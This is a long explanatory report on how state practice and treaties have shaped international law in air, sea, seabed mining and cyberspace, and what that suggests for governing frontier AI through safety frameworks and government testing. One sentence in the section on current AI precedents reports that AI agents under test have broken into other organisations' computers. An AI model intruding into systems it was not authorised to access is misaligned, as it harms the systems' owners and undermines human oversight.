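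In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding political commitments on exploring the Moon. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. More than 50 states have signed, and each signature is evidence of how that state interprets the treaty. Russia and China have not signed.

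The UN committee set up a working group on space resources in 2021. In 2026 the group was still discussing draft principles, under a work plan that runs until 2027. The principles would be recommendations rather than a treaty.

The legal gap on space mining has slowed binding agreement. The states most likely to mine can already rely on their own laws and on the Accords, so they lose little by waiting. The UN committee decides by consensus, so they, like any other member, can block a rule they dislike. Commercial mining in space has not begun, but governments, unlike those in 1967, already have a fair idea of whose companies would go first.

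## What happened in the air, at sea and in cyberspace, where practice came first?

In the air and at sea, governments acted on their own for years before they agreed on treaties, and the treaties mostly confirmed what they had already done. Governments have talked for more than a decade about mining the international seabed and about hacking one another's computers, but they have not finished writing binding rules on either.

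| Subject | First national claim, law or practice | Binding text | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace above a state | British law of 1911 | 1919 | 1922 |
| Continental shelf | US claim of 1945 | 1958 | 1964 |
| 200-mile zones | Chilean claim of 1947 | 1982 | 1994 |
| Mining the international seabed | US law of 1980 | 1982, revised in 1994 (detailed rules unfinished) | 1994 |
| Hacking by states | Spying by the 1980s | None | None |

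### Who owns the air?

In the years before 1910, German balloons kept landing in France, some with army officers aboard. The French government wanted to avoid a confrontation, so it invited other European states to agree on rules. Nineteen of them met in Paris from 18 May to 29 June 1910, according to a history by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

The French jurist Paul Fauchille argued that the air was free, like the high seas, and that a state could restrict flights only to protect itself. The Institute of International Law, a society of scholars, adopted this view in 1906. Other lawyers thought a state owned the air above it as it owned the ground, and national law already tended to support them. The French Civil Code of 1804 gave landowners the space above their soil, and *History of Air Law* traces the first air law to an order on balloons by Lenoir, a Paris police official.

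The delegates' drafts accepted in principle that a state could allow or forbid flights over its territory, but the talks broke down over whether a state had to admit foreign aircraft to any area open to its own. Germany and France thought it should, and Britain refused. The conference adjourned without a treaty and never met again.

Britain then acted alone, passing the Aerial Navigation Act of 1911, which let the government close British airspace to foreign aircraft. During the First World War, Britain, France and Germany all restricted access by national law. Neutral states also restricted access and enforced their rules, since free passage would have let other countries' bombers fly over their towns. Switzerland protested in November 1914 when British aircraft crossed its territory on their way to bomb a Zeppelin works, and Britain expressed regret. In February 1916 Dutch soldiers fired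 on a German Zeppelin that had drifted over one of their islands.

The victors wrote the *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919) in about seven months at the peace conference. It recognises that "every Power has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air space above its territory". "Every Power" includes states that had not joined. The short history of air law in *The Legal Impacts of COVID-19 in the Travel, Tourism and Hospitality Industry* concludes that the war settled the question of sovereignty, but the drafts of 1910 suggest that governments were already leaning towards it and that the war mainly removed the alternative.

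The negotiators gave the parties' aircraft a right of harmless passage in peacetime, set common standards for registering aircraft and licensing pilots, and created a permanent commission to update them. But they could not realistically reopen the question of who owned the airspace. The United States never ratified the convention, but it adopted the same principle of national ownership in its own law in 1926. In 1944 American negotiators tried to win airlines a general right to fly between countries. Britain and others resisted, and airlines have since relied mainly on deals between pairs of governments.

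### The continental shelf

The continental shelf is the shallow seabed around most continents. In 1945 a coastal state controlled only a narrow strip of sea, three miles wide in the American view, and no treaty settled who owned the oil further out. On 28 September the United States claimed the resources of the shelf off its coasts. Truman (1945) argued that the shelf was an extension of the land, that pools of oil often ran from one into the other, and that a country had to watch over activity off its shores for its own protection.

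Truman made clear in the closing lines that the claim was limited and that the waters above the shelf would remain high seas, where ships could still pass freely. No government seriously resisted it, probably because few countries could drill offshore and every coastal state could make the same claim for itself. *The U.S. Should Issue an Extended Continental Shelf Proclamation*, a report by the Heritage Foundation, a US think tank, claims that nobody has challenged any American maritime claim since 1945. That is a fair description of how governments received the 1945 claim, but it is no longer true of all American claims, because Russia rejected the outer limits that Washington announced in 2023.

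Other states soon copied the claim, and some went further. *Truman proclamations* (Dunlap, 2021) describes a "chain reaction" around the world. Mexico claimed its shelf within weeks. In 1946 Argentina claimed the water above its shelf as well. The seabed drops steeply off Chile's coast, leaving it very little shelf, so in June 1947 it claimed the sea out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), largely to protect its whaling companies. Peru followed in August. The United States protested to all three South American governments in 1948, but it had just shown them that a state could win rights at sea by proclamation.

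The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, began drafting rules on the shelf soon afterwards. The American Branch of the International Law Association (1952) noted that the commission's draft followed Truman's reasoning but set no definite limit on how far a state's rights extended. In 1958 a conference of 86 states in Geneva took about nine weeks to adopt a treaty on the shelf and three others on the sea. The shelf treaty gave each coastal state exclusive rights to the seabed out to a depth of 200 metres, or further if the resources there could be exploited.

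States had therefore settled in practice who owned the shelf before the conference began, and the delegates agreed to this quickly. The treaty could still have fixed the shelf's outer edge, but its exploitation test let the edge move outwards as drilling improved. The same conference failed to agree on the width of the territorial sea, the coastal strip that a state controls almost completely. A second conference in 1960 fell one vote short of an agreement.

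### Nine years at the conference table

The third UN conference on the law of the sea opened in December 1973, with almost every maritime question on its agenda. It adopted a treaty in April 1982. The treaty came into force in November 1994, almost 21 years after the conference opened.

The central bargain was between coastal states and naval powers. Many coastal states wanted a territorial sea of 12 miles and control of fish and minerals out to 200. A 12-mile limit would have put more than a hundred straits, including Gibraltar, entirely inside territorial waters, and the United States and the Soviet Union wanted their warships and submarines to keep passing through. The conference gave the coastal states their zones and the navies a right of transit. Delegates worked mostly by consensus and negotiated the treaty as a single package, so a state could not accept the parts it liked and reject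 the others. This made trades possible, but it also meant the whole treaty had to wait for the slowest subject.

Governments extended their fishing limits before the conference finished. Iceland had been extending its limits since the 1950s, and in 1975 it declared a 200-mile limit. Its coastguard cut the nets of British trawlers, and the British navy sent frigates to protect the boats. Britain gave way in June 1976 and declared its own 200-mile fishing limit from January 1977. The United States, which had opposed the South American claims for almost thirty years, passed a 200-mile fisheries law in 1976 to keep foreign fleets away from its coasts. The law left out tuna, which American boats were catching off Latin America.

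By 1982 no delegation could realistically have removed the 200-mile zone from the treaty, but delegates could still decide how much power a state had inside it. Ecuador and Peru had claimed something close to full sovereignty out to 200 miles, while the treaty gave coastal states only economic rights and kept navigation and overflight free. Ecuador accepted these limits when it joined in 2012. The treaty also set up a commission of scientists to review claims to continental shelf beyond 200 miles, and required compulsory settlement of many disputes. Coastal states probably had less need for a treaty because their early claims already gave them its main benefit.

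The deep seabed, which lies beyond any country's shelf, caused most of the delay after 1982. The treaty declared it the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there. Industrial countries objected to rules that would cap production and make mining companies share technology. In 1980 the US Congress had passed a seabed mining law, which The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes as an interim measure until the treaty was ready. Several other industrial states passed similar laws. The United States, Britain and West Germany then refused to sign the treaty, and in 1983 President Reagan proclaimed an American 200-mile economic zone anyway.

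Nobody mined the deep seabed under these laws, partly because metal prices fell. But if the industrial states had stayed out, the Authority would have lacked the members most able to pay for it. In July 1994, four months before the treaty took effect, governments adopted an agreement that removed the rules on technology and production and gave the main industrial states more power to block decisions. Most of them then joined. The United States signed the agreement, but its Senate has never approved the treaty. The outcome resembles the last row of the bargaining example above, where a state that can live without a deal gets its preferred terms.

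### Nauru's two-year deadline

The 1982 treaty reversed the Lotus principle for the deep seabed by barring companies from mining there without a contract from the Authority. The Authority has issued exploration contracts, but it has spent more than a decade drafting the mining code, its rules for commercial mining. Without a code, its members have not mined, which suits countries that oppose mining.

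The 1994 agreement contains a clause to prevent endless delay. If a company intends to apply for a mining contract, the government sponsoring it can ask the Authority's Council, its 36-member executive body, to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application.

Nauru, a Pacific island state, used this clause in the summer of 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without a code. The Council then set a new target of 2025, which it also missed.

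The deadline sped up the work. The Council added meetings, and delegates went through the draft in much more detail. But the deadline did not produce agreement, and may have made agreement harder by giving opponents a date to organise around. Palau, Fiji and Samoa launched an alliance for a moratorium in 2022. By August 2026 more than 45 countries supported one, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

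The penalty for missing the deadline was also weak. Delegates disagreed about whether "consider and provisionally approve" obliged the Council to approve an application, and no company had applied when the two years ran out. A government that opposed mining could therefore let the deadline pass and keep the status quo it preferred.

### Washington's alternative

In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including for areas outside any country's jurisdiction. The United States argues that mining there is a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). The Metals Company applied to Washington instead of the Authority. In January 2026 the US agency in charge, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial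 mining together. The next day, according to The Legal 500, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to expand its proposed mining area in the Pacific from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of the larger area overlaps with areas where sister companies hold exploration contracts from the Authority.

This gave the Authority's members a new reason to finish the code. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, called agreement "absolutely existential" in an interview for The Spokesman-Review's *Can nations agree how to mine the sea?*. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* reports that she had earlier expected the rules to take several more years, but said in March 2026 that she wanted them by the end of the year. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a campaign group, replied that a code would not bring back states that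 act alone. She counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements in the draft.

The talks since then support Wilson. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that the Council's March session left benefit-sharing, liability and environmental compensation unsettled. In July the Council postponed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The full membership met later that month and also failed to agree. Unlike in 1994, members have little prospect of winning over the United States by changing the text, so they would probably gain nothing from concessions.

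The Authority has put more effort into the companies it can reach. The Metals Company's American application was the main reason it opened an inquiry into whether its contractors were breaking their obligations. Two of the company's subsidiaries sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the chamber's first contentious case. Companies with American permits may also face lawsuits in countries that have written the treaty into their own law.

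NOAA expected to decide on the application by mid-December 2026, the company said in Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had announced no decision by early December. The US government has also leased seabed in its own waters, where its rights go back to the 1945 proclamation. In November it auctioned more than 31 million acres off American Samoa to a single company for $6 million. Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) notes that the leases allow only exploration, and that nobody has begun commercial deep-sea mining. Three days before the auction, a federal court had ruled against the government's environmental review. A later ruling over a sale near the Northern Mariana Islands did not automatically stop that sale either, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's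 *Court rules against deep-sea mining lease near Mariana Islands* (2026).

Practice has so far settled very little about how the international seabed is governed. The members can still decide where companies may mine, how much environmental damage to allow, who receives the money, and whether to allow mining at all. An American permit would not remove these powers, but a working mine outside the system would give other governments and companies an example to follow.

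### Talking about cyberspace since 1998

Russia first raised computer security in the UN General Assembly in 1998, with a resolution that diplomats now treat as the start of the talks. From 2004 the UN convened six successive groups of government experts, each with members from a limited number of states. Their reports required consensus and were not binding.

The group that finished in 2013 made the main legal advance by agreeing that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers. The next group, in 2015, listed the Charter principles that mattered most and added eleven voluntary norms. For example, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies.

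The 2017 group failed because its members could not agree on how international law applied, according to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a study of the UN talks. Western experts wanted the report to confirm that states could defend themselves and take countermeasures under existing law. Cuba's expert publicly objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. In 2018 the General Assembly passed two rival resolutions. Russia's set up a working group open to all UN members, and the United States' set up another expert group. The two groups met in parallel from 2019, and both reached consensus in 2021, mostly by confirming and refining earlier reports.

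A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025 and produced three versions of its final report before states accepted one. Global Partners Digital (2025), a London-based digital rights group, called international law arguably the working group's most divisive subject. The United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), the adopted text, still lists eleven norms and allows for more. The group's main new achievement was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. The forum's specialist groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

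Deadlines worked better in the cyber talks than they did for seabed mining. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* argues that the working group's closing date forced states to settle on a text, and that a permanent forum loses this pressure. The new forum will hold a review conference every five years, but it will continue whatever happens there. The comparison with Nauru's deadline suggests that the pressure also worked because the cyber reports were not binding, so states gave up little by accepting them.

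### Is there a gap at all?

In 1945, governments mostly agreed that no clear rule covered offshore oil. In the cyber talks, one of the main disputes is whether a legal gap exists. Gronke and Steinbrecher record two camps. The EU, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Australia and others say existing law is enough and states should work out how to apply it. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others say computers create situations the old rules do not cover, so states need a new treaty. Brazil, the Philippines and others think discussing existing law could eventually lead to new rules.

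Each camp has something to gain from its legal argument. Existing law lets a state respond to attacks with countermeasures and, in serious cases, force, which is useful to governments with strong cyber forces and allies. Relying on it also spares them a long negotiation over a treaty that would be very hard to verify. *Всемирный механизм в действии*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Russia says the greatest danger is the use of computers to undermine sovereignty and interfere in other states' affairs. A treaty built on that idea could help governments keep out foreign information as well as foreign hackers. Calling for a treaty also has few drawbacks for Russia while negotiations have not begun, and it implies that the present rules are too unclear to condemn anyone.

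The July 2026 debate in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) shows how flexible these arguments are. Israel said that existing law applies and that no new treaty is needed. It also warned against assuming that rules made for physical domains carry over automatically to cyberspace, and pointed out that states had developed sea, air and space law only after long deliberation. Together, these positions would leave a state with advanced cyber forces a lot of freedom, because it would be bound only by general rules whose meaning remained open.

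Smaller states had practical reasons for caution. Kiribati, a Pacific state of about 120,000 people, sent three delegates, who between them also ran its national cybersecurity, incident response and legal work. They said three years of talks on the UN convention against cybercrime had taken up nearly all their capacity and left their networks no better defended. Kiribati did not oppose new obligations but wanted help applying the old ones first. Malawi said the most significant gap was between what states had agreed to do and what they did.

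Few governments have said in detail what they think the law requires. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 states that have published positions. The EU told the July meeting that more than 100 had done so, but this includes the joint positions of the EU and the African Union, which can hide wide differences among their members.

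The cybercrime convention shows that governments can write a binding treaty on cyberspace. Russia proposed it in 2019, delegates negotiated it between 2022 and 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. It deals mainly with criminals and police cooperation. Governments have not accepted equally binding limits on their own intelligence agencies and armed forces.

Meanwhile, states' conduct has changed little. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, a commentary on the new forum, argues that the gap between what states agree at the UN and what they do has never been wider. Its main example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which it says have taken about $75 billion from victims since 2020 while local authorities ignored the fraud or helped. States had agreed in 2015 not to knowingly let their territory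 be used this way.

Decades of practice have made spying through computer networks routine, and a treaty is unlikely to end it, just as satellite overflight was already too established to undo by the time states wrote the space treaty. Cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids have not gained the same acceptance. Governments usually deny them when accused, so a treaty could still ban them without asking any state to give up a right it openly claims. Enforcing the ban would be harder, because investigators would have to show which government was responsible.

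The cyber talks resemble a possible AI negotiation more closely than the sea or air cases do. In both fields, private companies own most of the technology, and governments struggle to observe one another's activities. A government that wanted to avoid an AI treaty could argue that human rights law and the precautionary principle already cover it. A government that had fallen behind could call for a treaty, partly to slow the leaders.

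## When does unregulated practice become law?

Practice becomes customary law only when states both repeat it and believe that the law requires or permits it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. States accepted within a few years of the first launches that satellites may pass over their territory, but they still disagree about how the law applies to spying through computer networks, which governments have done for decades.

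### How custom forms

The UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explains how to identify a customary rule. Judges usually start with what states do. This practice includes military operations, laws, court rulings and official statements, and it may consist of words alone, such as diplomatic protests. Doing nothing counts only if a government deliberately held back. Secret conduct does not count until other states learn of it.

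The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. Not every state has to take part, but judges must look at the "specially affected" states, those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. The commission warns that these are not simply the powerful states. Occasional breaches do not disprove a rule, especially if the state responsible denies them or pleads an exception, because either response implies that there is a rule to break. For example, governments that deny attacking hospitals' computers strengthen the case that such attacks are unlawful.

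Judges then ask whether states act as they do because they believe customary law requires it. States roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but nobody thinks this is a legal duty. A state that acts only to comply with a treaty or its own domestic law has not shown that it believes in a customary rule either.

Other states' reactions help show whether a practice has become law. Silence can count as acceptance if a government knew about the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and had a reason to, usually because the practice harmed its interests. A state that objects while a rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is not bound by it. The objection can be purely verbal, but the state must make it clearly to other governments and repeat it whenever silence might imply acceptance. Some states used such objections to resist a 12-mile territorial sea. An objection made after the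 rule has formed is too late, but if many states object in time, the rule does not form.

### The North Sea cases

The leading judgment on how much practice is enough to make law came from the International Court of Justice (1969), in a dispute over dividing the North Sea seabed. West Germany's coast curves inwards between Denmark and the Netherlands, and both neighbours wanted equidistance lines. Every point on such a line is equally far from the nearest coast on each side. Because of the curve, the lines would have converged and left West Germany a small wedge of seabed.

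The 1958 treaty on the continental shelf prescribed equidistance where neighbours could not agree on a boundary and no special circumstances applied. West Germany had not ratified it, so Denmark and the Netherlands had to argue that equidistance had become customary law. When the International Court of Justice ruled, states had signed the treaty only about ten years earlier, and it had been in force for less than five. The Court held that a short time was not in itself a bar, but that state practice in that time had to be "both extensive and virtually uniform", include the specially affected states, and show that states recognised a legal duty.

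Equidistance failed this test. The judges heard of about fifteen boundaries drawn by the method. More than half the states concerned had joined the treaty or soon did, so they were presumably applying it. The others might have chosen the method because it was convenient, and the Court saw "not a shred of evidence" that they felt obliged to. Almost all the boundaries ran between coasts that faced each other, where equidistance works well, and not between neighbours on the same coast. The judges added that even many more examples would not have been enough unless the states believed the law required them to use the method.

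The Court treated differently the more basic rule that a coastal state has exclusive rights over its shelf. States joining the 1958 treaty could opt out of the equidistance article, but not out of the articles defining the shelf and the rights over it. The Court inferred that governments already saw those articles as reflecting existing or emerging custom. It also credited the Truman proclamation with setting out the rules of law in this field. A claim one government made in 1945 had thus become general law within 24 years, but the equidistance method for dividing the shelf had not.

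The case also shows how a disputed custom can hold up an agreement. The Court found that the three governments' negotiations in 1965 and 1966 had failed because Denmark and the Netherlands were convinced that the law already bound West Germany and saw no reason to compromise. The judges told all three to negotiate again and to be willing to change their positions. The governments signed boundary treaties in January 1971, less than two years after the judgment. Their disagreement over the law had probably hindered bargaining more than an acknowledged gap would have.

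The Court noted that states can generally agree among themselves to depart from customary rules. If custom came to protect a freedom to train AI models of any size, the United States and China could still limit training by treaty. But each would be giving up a recognised right instead of a freedom that others tolerated, and would probably ask for more in return.

### How quickly can it happen?

According to Scharf's *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law* (2014), French jurisprudence traditionally required at least forty years of practice for an international custom, and German doctrine thirty. Lepard's *Customary International Law as a Dynamic Process* (2022) explains that traditionalists see good reasons for keeping custom hard to create and change. One is consent, since a rule that forms within a few years can bind a state that never agreed to it and did not object in time.

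Bin Cheng, a specialist in air and space law, asked in 1965 whether the UN's resolutions on outer space were "instant" custom. He argued that custom consists only of what states believe the law to be, so it can form as soon as they share a belief, without any practice. On this view a UN resolution is not binding, but it can be evidence of the belief. Cheng nevertheless concluded that the space resolutions did not bind UN members. Mejía-Lemos (2015) argues in *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later* that the core of the theory is that custom needs no practice, not that it can form quickly, and that the conduct of states and courts does not support the theory. The International Law Commission also rejected instant custom. It said that some time must pass for a practice to emerge, and that a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself.

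Michael Scharf, an American law professor, proposes a more moderate theory. He thinks custom still needs practice, but that it can form much faster and with less practice than usual in times of fundamental change, which he calls "Grotian moments" after the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. His main example is the trial of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. The UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the trial's principles in December 1946, and courts have since treated them as custom, although states took another half century to agree on a permanent criminal court. His other examples are space law, the extension of war crimes to civil wars, and the continental shelf, where half the world's coastal states made claims within five years of Truman's proclamation.

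Scharf tested the idea in court when he drafted a brief for prosecutors at the tribunal for the Khmer Rouge's crimes in Cambodia. He argued that a doctrine holding members of a criminal group responsible for one another's crimes had quickly become customary law through the Nuremberg trials. The tribunal's judges accepted two forms of the doctrine. They rejected a third, the broadest, which covers foreseeable crimes outside the group's plan, because they doubted that the Nuremberg judges had applied it.

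He also describes two cases in which a new rule seemed to be forming but did not. Many governments supported NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 to protect Kosovo's Albanians, and their support might have created a right of humanitarian intervention. But the main governments involved stressed that the operation was exceptional, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 made others fear that states would abuse such a right. After the September 2001 attacks, many states accepted American strikes on al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Washington then claimed a much broader right to strike terrorists abroad, and the International Court pushed back in 2004 and 2005.

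James Green, a law professor, agrees that custom sometimes forms quickly, but doubts that Scharf has found a new element in the process. In his review of Scharf's 2013 book, *Customary International Law in Times of Fundamental Change*, Green treats upheaval as one of many factors that affect how much practice is enough. He also points out that the continental shelf and space law were already the two standard examples of "instant custom". All six of Scharf's cases followed a great upheaval, so upheaval cannot explain why four produced law and two did not, and the reactions of other states explain the difference better.

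Nobody can say exactly when a practice becomes law. Maurice Mendelson, a British international lawyer, compared the process to building a house, which becomes a house at some point between the first stone and the last coat of paint. *The Custom-Making Moment in Customary International Law* argues that lawyers always assume there is a moment when practice becomes law but never trace it. A government worried about a rival's practice therefore has to object early, without knowing how much time it has.

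### Why companies cannot make custom

The commission also concluded that corporate conduct neither creates nor expresses customary law. It matters only if states endorse it or react to it. The Metals Company's application to mine the Pacific seabed sets no legal precedent, for example, but an American permit would be state practice. Likewise, an AI company's training of large models would not by itself contribute to customary law, no matter how many it trained.

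Private AI developers' practices can still shape the law through governments. A government's laws, official guidance to companies, own commercial activities and public statements that some kind of training is lawful all count as state practice. A government's failure to limit training does not count if it has never considered doing so. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise concludes that it is still up to states to turn international soft law on AI into domestic law.

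Safety rules, too, would help create an international duty only if governments showed that they regulate because they think international law requires it. The EU, California and South Korea have all put duties on large AI developers, but through their own legislation. Letting companies train freely is also weak evidence of a customary rule, because the Lotus principle already allows it. Other states' silence would be stronger evidence if they knew what was being trained and had reason to think it harmed them.

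### Precedents that are not law

A practice can also be hard to change even when no law protects it, partly because companies that have invested in it lobby against limits. This pressure fades as their equipment wears out. The ozone negotiators took this into account by phasing in the cuts to CFCs over about a decade.

Early practice also gives negotiators a template, as Truman's proclamation did for the continental shelf. The first government to write a rule down therefore has more influence than its legal authority alone would give it. But negotiators don't have to copy the rule, and they can keep its structure while changing the numbers.

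Expectations can be the hardest to undo. By the mid-1970s governments expected 200-mile fishing limits to spread, and any state that kept its old limit would have let foreign boats fish near its coast while its own boats lost access elsewhere. Britain declared its own 200-mile limit within months of giving way to Iceland's. States had reason to extend their limits even if they did not believe that the law required it. A single state usually cannot reverse such an expectation, but a treaty lets several states change course together.

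Unlike these other effects, legal precedent binds states that dislike it, and they cannot withdraw from it as they can from many treaties. The other effects work faster, do not depend on anyone's legal beliefs, and can start with companies.

### Does practice usually win?

If practice generally settled the rules before treaties did, a state that wanted a treaty on AI would have to hurry. The table sorts eleven of the cases described earlier by whether the treaty confirmed existing practice, came before practice was settled, or reversed what states were doing.

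| Outcome | Subject | Practice before the treaty | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice fixed the rule | Airspace | National controls from 1911 | 1919, confirmed |
| Practice fixed the rule | Continental shelf | Claims from 1945 | 1958, confirmed |
| Practice fixed the rule | 200-mile zones | Claims from 1947 | 1982, confirmed with limits |
| Practice fixed the rule | Satellites passing overhead | Flights from 1957, without protest | 1967, confirmed |
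| Treaty fixed it first | Ownership of Antarctica | Rival claims, none settled | 1959, froze claims |
| Treaty fixed it first | Ownership of the Moon | No claims | 1967, banned claims |
| Treaty fixed it first | Deep seabed mining | Exploration only | 1982, required an international contract |
| Treaty reversed the practice | Building battleships | Arms race under way | 1922, stopped until the end of 1936 |
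| Treaty reversed the practice | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Tests from 1945 | 1963, banned for parties |
| Treaty reversed the practice | CFC production | Decades of production | 1987, cut and later phased out |
| Treaty reversed the practice | Landmines | Decades of use | 1997, banned for parties |

In eight of the eleven cases, states had an established practice before the treaty. The treaty confirmed that practice in four and reversed it in four. This even split is not a reliable estimate of how often practice becomes law, because the sample is small and the cases are well known partly because they ended in treaties. A list built from treaties leaves out practices that nobody managed to regulate, such as spying through computer networks, so it makes practice look weaker than it is. Some scores are also debatable. The 200-mile zones could count as a partial reversal, since the 1982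 treaty gave coastal states less than Ecuador and Peru had claimed.

The practices that survived mostly involved claims that every similar state could copy. Any state could control its own airspace, and any coastal state could claim its continental shelf or a fishing zone, so each new claim gave other governments a reason to make their own instead of protesting. Satellites were an exception, because only two states could launch them at first. But both states wanted to keep launching them, and the satellites did no visible harm to the countries below.

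The treaties reversed practices that governments could benefit from giving up together. Battleships cost too much, fallout and ozone loss harmed the states that caused them, and mines kept injuring civilians after wars ended. Giving up these practices was also easier than it looks, because the nuclear powers could test underground and CFC producers could sell substitutes. Where governments saw no good alternative, they often stayed out, as France and China did with the test ban and the largest military powers did with the landmine ban.

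Where a treaty came first, hardly anyone was making money from the activity yet. The bans on owning the Moon and on new claims in Antarctica have lasted, but the rules on mining have come under strain as companies have taken an interest. Early treaties also do not guarantee later ones. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, argues that neither treaties nor state practice now works as a route to new space law, because competing national interests have stalled treaty talks and practice has not produced coherent binding norms.

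Frontier AI training resembles both the practices that survived and the ones that treaties reversed. No state claims an exclusive right to train, and governments could decide that limits would make them all safer, as they did with nuclear tests. But training is profitable, as offshore oil was, and has no obvious substitute. The nearest equivalent of underground testing would be allowing smaller or better-supervised training runs.

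## Which AI practices are setting precedents now?

Companies cannot make customary law, but lawmakers can copy their practices, and governments add practices of their own. Since 2023, developers have published safety frameworks, the US government has begun vetting models before release, company leaders have signed pledges, and AI agents under test have broken into other organisations' computers. Lawmakers in Europe and parts of the United States have made the frameworks binding. The other three practices have much less legal backing.

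### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's written plan that lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model has them. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, traces the idea to early 2023. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and its advisers worked out what to ask of companies and called it a "responsible scaling policy".

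Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made similar promises to governments. Each agreed to publish a framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

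The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the European Commission completed a Code of Practice that does, and its safety chapter centers on a safety framework that each company writes for itself. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. Most leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta refused. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires a framework from developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

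| | Company policies (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company | The company, but it must cover four named risks | The company |
| Must it stop if safeguards fall short? | Promised | Promised | Yes, for signatories | No |
| Outside testing | Optional | Optional | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must describe its approach |
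| Reporting serious incidents | No fixed duty | No fixed duty | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Penalty | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

Lawmakers adopted the basic design, in which a company sets thresholds, tests for them and applies safeguards when a model crosses one. They added deadlines and penalties, and the EU Code added outside testing. California left out the promise to stop, which was the most demanding part of the 2023 policies. Neither the EU Code nor California's law gives a number or test result at which every company must hold back a model.

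SB 53 turns part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty, because California can fine a company that breaks its own framework. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less, and they can rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish and explain any important change. In April 2025, before the law passed, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

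The frameworks sometimes affect what companies release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests found it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). OpenAI chose both the standards and the tests, so outsiders cannot tell from this decision how strict they are.

The design has also spread. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a similar framework in July 2025, though Chinese law does not require one. In Washington, the argument is about who should judge whether a framework is good enough. OpenAI has proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and barring states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology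 (2026), a US think tank. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that many building blocks already exist, including companies' voluntary commitments. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to hold each published framework to minimum federal standards and have independent bodies check compliance (ARI, 2026).

### Government access before release

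Government testing of AI models also began voluntarily. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their major models before release. Other developers later made similar agreements.

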